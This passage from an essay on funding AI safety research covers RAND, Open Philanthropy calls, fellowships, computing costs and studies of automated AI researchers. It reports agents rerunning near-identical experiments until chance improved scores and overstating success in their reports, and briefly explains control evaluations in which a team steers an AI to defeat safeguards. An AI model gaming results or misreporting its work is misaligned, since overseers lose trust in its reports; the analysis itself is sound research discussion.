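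It is hard to say what the gifts achieved. Open Philanthropy has published what Matheny chose to support but does not appear to have published an evaluation of the results. Because RAND mixes gifts with its own income, outsiders can't easily match a report to a donor. In late 2023 journalists reported that RAND's staff had helped to draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics objected that a donor with strong views on AI was paying for research at an organisation with so much influence. RAND might have advised on the order without the gifts, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

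### Calls that list the topics

Since then, much of the new money for AI safety research has come with a list of topics. Open Philanthropy (2025) described 21 research areas in its call for proposals, starred its favourites, and warned applicants that it would be harder to persuade about some of the others.

The call also set conditions on how people should do the research. One favourite area was "control evaluations", which test whether safeguards would work even if an AI system were trying to defeat them. One team builds the safeguards, and another controls the AI system and tries to make it cause harm before the first team catches it and shuts it down. Applicants had to propose realistic tasks, a set of safeguards and a strong attacking team. But they could choose the tasks and design the experiment, so they had more freedom than Bob Holliday did when RAND told him to estimate the size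 of rocket pumps.

Favaloro, who makes grants in this field for Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of specialist staff had limited the organisation's funding for technical work, and that it had found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. A list can reduce these difficulties by making proposals easier to compare and showing newcomers what a good one might look like. But the staff may have found so few partly because proposals in unfamiliar areas are harder to judge and may look less ready.

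Britain has two public schemes of this kind. The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with an initial £15 million, and published a research agenda to guide applicants. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is based on one technical idea, that people could use mathematical proofs to check whether an AI system will act safely. This gives a programme director much more control than a list of 21 areas does. It may suit an idea that needs several teams to build parts that fit together, but if the idea is wrong, most of the money will have gone to work that depends on it.

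Mentored fellowships guide researchers more than they set topics. In 2020 the Future of Humanity Institute ran a six-week summer fellowship alongside its freer two-year programme. It accepted 27 of about 300 applicants, and each fellow normally worked on a project with a mentor, according to *Review of FHI’s Summer Research Fellowship 2020*. The best-known programme today is MATS, which matches people early in their careers with established AI safety researchers. Its applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, and it is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard.

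| Scheme | Who chooses the question? | How long is the support? | Who gives advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute staff | Mostly the researcher | Two or three years, sometimes longer | Colleagues |
| Research Scholars Programme | The scholar | Two years | A personal adviser and a chosen board |
| Long-Term Future Fund | The applicant, with the committee's approval | Often a year or less | Usually nobody from the fund |
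| Gifts to RAND | RAND's president and managers | Up to the president | RAND colleagues |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | The applicant, within listed areas | Varies with the project | Varies with the project |
| Mentored fellowships | Usually the mentor and fellow together | Weeks or months | The mentor |

### Did newcomers need more guidance?

The scholars' comments and Sempere's finding about experience suggest that beginners often did not know what to do with their freedom. The popularity of MATS suggests that they want guidance, though many may apply because it is a good way to get a job. None of this proves that mentored beginners do better research. Selective fellowships choose people who would probably do well anyway, as RAND did.

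There is still good reason to expect guidance to help in this field. A young mathematician at RAND could tell whether a proof was correct, and colleagues soon told him if the problem was dull. In AI safety, people disagree about which problems matter and what would count as solving them. A beginner working alone can easily spend a year on something an experienced researcher would have recognised as a dead end.

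The best time for freedom is different for a researcher than for a project. Under the economic model of scientists' control, a project should have freedom in its early stages and direction near the end, when there is a product to finish. A researcher may do better starting with a mentor's problem and choosing freely later. Bellman partly followed this order, since he was already an established mathematician when RAND let him spend years on dynamic programming. The first problem need not take long, so a fund could pay for three months with a mentor and then let the best people choose their work for two or three years.

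But mentors can also make beginners too cautious about new ideas. Someone who needs a mentor's reference will hesitate to say that the mentor's whole approach is wrong. One of the Oxford scholars arrived with a fairly specific idea of what to work on and liked having room for independent study. A fellowship built around mentors might have suited this person less.

### Did directed money make the field too uniform?

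Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues in *What just happened?* that the AI safety field became too willing to accept practical experiments on the systems companies were building, as researchers moved away from trying to understand intelligence in general. He dates this change to roughly when OpenAI began and Open Philanthropy became active in AI safety. Researchers justified the experiments by their expected consequences, and Ngo thinks they could find such a justification for almost anything.

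One of his examples is a method that trains language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Researchers at OpenAI developed it partly to make AI systems follow human wishes, and the company then used it in ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success drew billions of dollars into building more powerful AI. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. Ngo disagrees, because OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained with ratings to those from a model more than 100 times larger without this training.

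Ngo's account is better evidence about AI companies than about grants. Most of the people he describes worked for OpenAI and other companies, which had commercial reasons to favor practical work. Open Philanthropy became active at about the same time, but so did many researchers who had noticed how well large neural networks performed. Ngo accepts that those who expected such networks to keep improving have been right so far. Some agreement about what to study was therefore sensible, and researchers would probably have reached it without a funder's encouragement.

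Still, a large funder can make agreement stronger than the evidence justifies. Some theorists complain that colleagues take jobs running experiments they don't believe in because that work is funded. Four of the areas that Open Philanthropy starred in 2025 began from the behaviour of existing language models: inputs that make them misbehave, control evaluations, hidden faults that researchers plant in them, and better ways to train them to follow rules. These areas address different questions, but all four would lose much of their value if the most dangerous future systems worked very differently than these models.

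Defenders of the practical approach reply that theory has already been tried without enough success. Ngo favours agent foundations, which looks for general mathematical principles of how an intelligent agent reasons and acts. Even some people who have worked on it doubt that it has much to do with the AI systems companies are building now. Ngo answers that great theories, such as Newton's, also looked impossible before anyone found them. That is true, but so did many theories that nobody ever found, and a funder can't tell in advance whether this one will be found. It makes sense to keep funding some theorists, especially since they cost little.

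Funding with few conditions would not automatically make the field more varied, because people who share friends, forums and assumptions may choose similar questions even when nobody tells them to. The Long-Term Future Fund's committee and many of its applicants came from the same small community, and one Oxford scholar remarked on the programme's "extremely consequentialist flavour". Transformer quotes Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist, who compared academics' suspicion of AI safety to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

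To get more variety, a funder would have to change who chooses the researchers. It could let people from outside the field, such as mathematicians or engineers who have never worked on AI safety, distribute part of its money, even to people its own staff would reject. Some recipients would waste the money, but the funder would be less likely to miss a good idea just because its staff did not share the assumptions behind it.

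## Does the model suit AI research, which needs costly computing and moves fast?

A mathematician at RAND in 1950 could do a great deal with a salary and some paper. Many AI safety researchers also need access to AI models and the computing power to train, run and study them. The companies with most of both also hire such researchers at very high pay. The field changes quickly, and AI systems have begun to do parts of the research.

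### What an outside researcher needs

Much useful work on AI safety is still cheap. Theorists need little more than RAND's theorists did, and Wallsten argues that governance scholars need no access to private models. Experiments on small models that anyone can download also cost little. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested ways of making such models safer. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one advanced chip, which would cost $1.50 if the chip rents for $3 an hour.

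Costs rise quickly when researchers run larger experiments or use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely by themselves. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent $3,000 to spend on a leading model during a six-day project, and paid for its chips separately. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test that allowed each of two models 3,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $9,000 at $3 per chip-hour. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant of $37,000 would cover a few projects like these but leave nothing for a salary.

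OpenAI's researchers use far more. In October 2026 its median researcher used about $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year. Wallsten budgeted half of that for all the computing and data at his proposed institute.

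Outsiders don't need to match this spending, because OpenAI's researchers build models as well as study them, and OpenAI doesn't pay list price for its own products. But the median had risen 62% in a month, so a funder who fixed a computing budget for five years could soon find it much too small.

Public schemes can supply computing power. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, has more than 5,000 chips, so it could do 3,000 chip-hours of work in well under an hour. Since 2024 the US government has run a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which offers academics computing time, some of it donated by companies. Amazon's cloud business promised up to £5 million in computing credits to Britain's Alignment Project.

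However, a supercomputer does not give researchers access to a model that a company keeps private. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited what the model would do in advanced AI research. Chen and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic or held its fellowship, could experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. Outsiders can rarely study a leading model at that stage.

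The cost of large experiments is a reason for more direction. In the earlier example of parallel lines of research, a good director's knowledge was worth most when each line was expensive. But the funder could still pay salaries without conditions and ask for a short proposal only when someone wants a lot of computing, much as observatories do for telescope time. It could also negotiate access to private models for everyone it supports, since a company is more likely to listen to a large funder than to one researcher.

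### Can freedom still attract people?

AI companies can now offer researchers secret data, advanced computers and urgent problems, as RAND did, and they pay extremely well. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive replied that only a few senior people got such offers.

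If an AI company offers someone $1 million a year, an independent institute would have to pay $700,000 even if that person accepted 30% less in exchange for freedom, the top of the range in Stern's study of young biologists. That is more than three times the $214,000 average that Wallsten budgeted for his resident scholars. Some people will accept a much larger cut because they distrust the companies or want to publish criticism of them, but a funder can't expect freedom alone to make up the difference for most of the people whom companies want.

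Someone who leaves a company may also get less done. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power, according to iXBT (2026), a Russian technology site. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the company's newest model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024 (Infobae, 2026). Both surveys were OpenAI's own and asked about hypothetical choices. Outsiders can also pay to use the models that companies release, so the loss in output would depend a good deal on their computing budget.

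Companies can't always offer their safety researchers good conditions either. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very capable AI. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned the next year and complained that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. He moved to Anthropic, another AI company, rather than to an independent institute. His choice suggests that people who are dissatisfied with one company may still want the resources of another.

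Competition for staff is a reason to give researchers less direction, because lasting freedom is the main thing an outside funder can promise more credibly than a company can. But an institute that offers freedom without computing would mostly attract people who need little computing, such as theorists and economists. That may suit a small funder, but one that wants experimenters would have to hire fewer people and equip them better.

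### How long should a grant last?

AI researchers may not have the fifteen years or so that RAND's researchers took to develop their ideas about nuclear strategy. In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. In November, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, the first public model it rates "High" in capability for AI self-improvement.

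A company's target may also help it attract investors and staff, so it is not a neutral forecast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI's effects on the economy and society will take decades.

The best length for a project depends heavily on who is right. Suppose that a ten-year project would be worth 10, and that five two-year projects, done one after another, would be worth 1 each. Suppose also that a project is worth nothing if AI systems can do the same work before it ends. If the chance of this happening is *h* in each year, the expected values are

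- 10 × (1 − *h*)¹⁰ for the ten-year project
- (1 − *h*)² + (1 − *h*)⁴ + (1 − *h*)⁶ + (1 − *h*)⁸ + (1 − *h*)¹⁰ for the five short ones

| Chance of automation each year | Time until automation is as likely as not | Ten-year project | Five two-year projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| 14% | 4.6 years | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 1.1 | 1.6 |

With these invented values, the long project is better unless automation will probably arrive within about four and a half years. The example undervalues long projects, because half a theory may still be useful. Some human work would also become more valuable if automation were close. For example, a good method of checking automated research would be most valuable just before people began to rely on that research.

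The speed of the field is also a reason to give researchers long appointments with little direction. A researcher with five years of secure pay and no fixed topic can drop a question as soon as an AI system can answer it, but one with a five-year project grant may have to carry on. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete without help rose from an estimated 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, although OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. If a committee took seven months to approve a study of what agents can't do, the study might be out of date before it began.

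Forecasts also affect how quickly a funder should spend. Wallsten's institute would spend about 14% of its planned endowment in three years. Someone who expects research to be automated by 2028 might find this far too slow, though the remaining money could then buy automated research, perhaps very cheaply. The case for spending early is strongest for work that people need before they hand research over to machines, including ways to check the machines' results.

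### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen and colleagues tested how much safety research AI agents can already do. They chose ten known faults in AI models, such as deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small model, trained it and submitted it for scoring. It could then see the other agents' results and build on them.

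The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new method closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 would close half the gap to 1.0. Each fault had three to five tests, and the team combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, even though its ordinary average would be 60%. The team also kept one test hidden from the agents and rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

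According to a summary by Anthropic, the agents found methods that closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's result on the hidden test. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six people's ideas closed an average of 20%. The best human proposal did much better than that average, since Anthropic puts the agents' best method on deception only 20% ahead of it.

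The comparison was also unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had one attempt, with no chance to improve their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The highest of many uncertain scores is usually too high. If 150 methods were equally good and the typical error in a score were 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. Success on the hidden test shows that the improvement was not all luck, but it does not show that the agents have better ideas than experienced researchers.

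The cost is still impressively low. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960. Training 150 models for half an hour each, at $3 an hour, would add about $225. The total of about $1,185 is close to the $1,200 that eight hours of a human researcher's time cost Anthropic at $150 an hour, but the agents' total excludes the computing for scoring and supervision.

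Chen and colleagues also gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 new runs and compared these with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own approach. The human ideas made no clear difference. But all the runs drew on the same survey of published human research, and the agents could abandon the idea they were given. More importantly, people had already chosen the faults, selected the tests and written the rules. The result suggests that these agents didn't need help choosing a method, but the experiment didn't test whether they could have chosen the problem.

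The agents explored rather little when left to themselves. When they worked on the tendency to agree with users, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique from earlier research. The team then ran two agents that could test only methods an AI judge considered new. These agents scored as well or better, but in a separate audit one of their winning methods did much better than before and the other did worse. A funder who wants variety may therefore have to ask for it, whether the researchers are people or AI agents.

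### Where agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got a very different result. They asked agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' papers, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Their first ideas were sensible and resembled the original authors' early approaches. But they gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts were not good enough, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both spent less than half of their $3,000.

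Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it sells the model that did well in Anthropic's own study. Still, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was run on one of the questions, it failed in much the same way.

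The most obvious difference between the two studies is that Anthropic's agents received a reliable score after every attempt. But agents can do poorly even when they can measure their progress, as they did in the test that Owen and Bye describe. They had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. After an adjustment for slower training, the best result reached only 15% of the paper's improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better number, and they overstated their success in their reports.

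The standard of comparison also matters, because Chen and colleagues compared their agents' ideas with ones that people had developed in a day or less, while Owen and Bye required theirs to match a finished piece of research. Current agents are probably very good at searching known methods for something that improves a score, and much worse at work that needs a new idea or a change of plan.

### Is choosing the question now the scarce skill?

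*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. People supplied the topics and budgets, and the agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. In a blind comparison reported in another iXBT article (2026), the agents' papers scored 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, against 7.00 for human papers, but 7.05 for novelty, against 7.45. The judges were also AI systems, so the small difference in novelty is weak evidence. The agents' tendency to choose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests is stronger evidence.

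People at OpenAI still credit humans with most ideas. According to Infobae, they said every central idea they named in GPT-6 Astra came from humans. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

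Choosing the question has probably become a larger part of what people contribute, since agents can do much of the work that follows. Good judgment during that work is also scarce. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents good questions, but the agents still failed because they couldn't judge weak evidence or tell when to start again. Someone also has to turn a vague worry about AI into a test that agents can work on. Anthropic's study depended on people having done this for ten faults, and nobody has done it for many of the more serious ones.

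*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why this could be dangerous. Some safety questions have no clear test, so people must judge the answer by reading the argument. If automated researchers keep making the same subtle mistake, their work may look convincing and leave developers wrongly confident that a new system is safe. More automated research would not remove this problem, and might make it worse by giving people more to read.

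These results are another reason to give researchers freedom over their methods, since one person with several agents can now try many approaches for little money. They also mean that funders should pay for more checking. Researchers at RAND could read and criticize one another's drafts because there were few enough to read. Checking the agents' 936 studies would take one expert nearly four working years at a study a day. An institute like RAND might now need more people to check research than to produce it.

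A funder would also have to train researchers. Many learn to recognise a bad result through small assignments like Bob Holliday's on rocket pumps. AI agents can already do much of this work. A funder may have to keep paying beginners to do some of it, even when an agent would be cheaper, so that enough people can judge what the agents produce.
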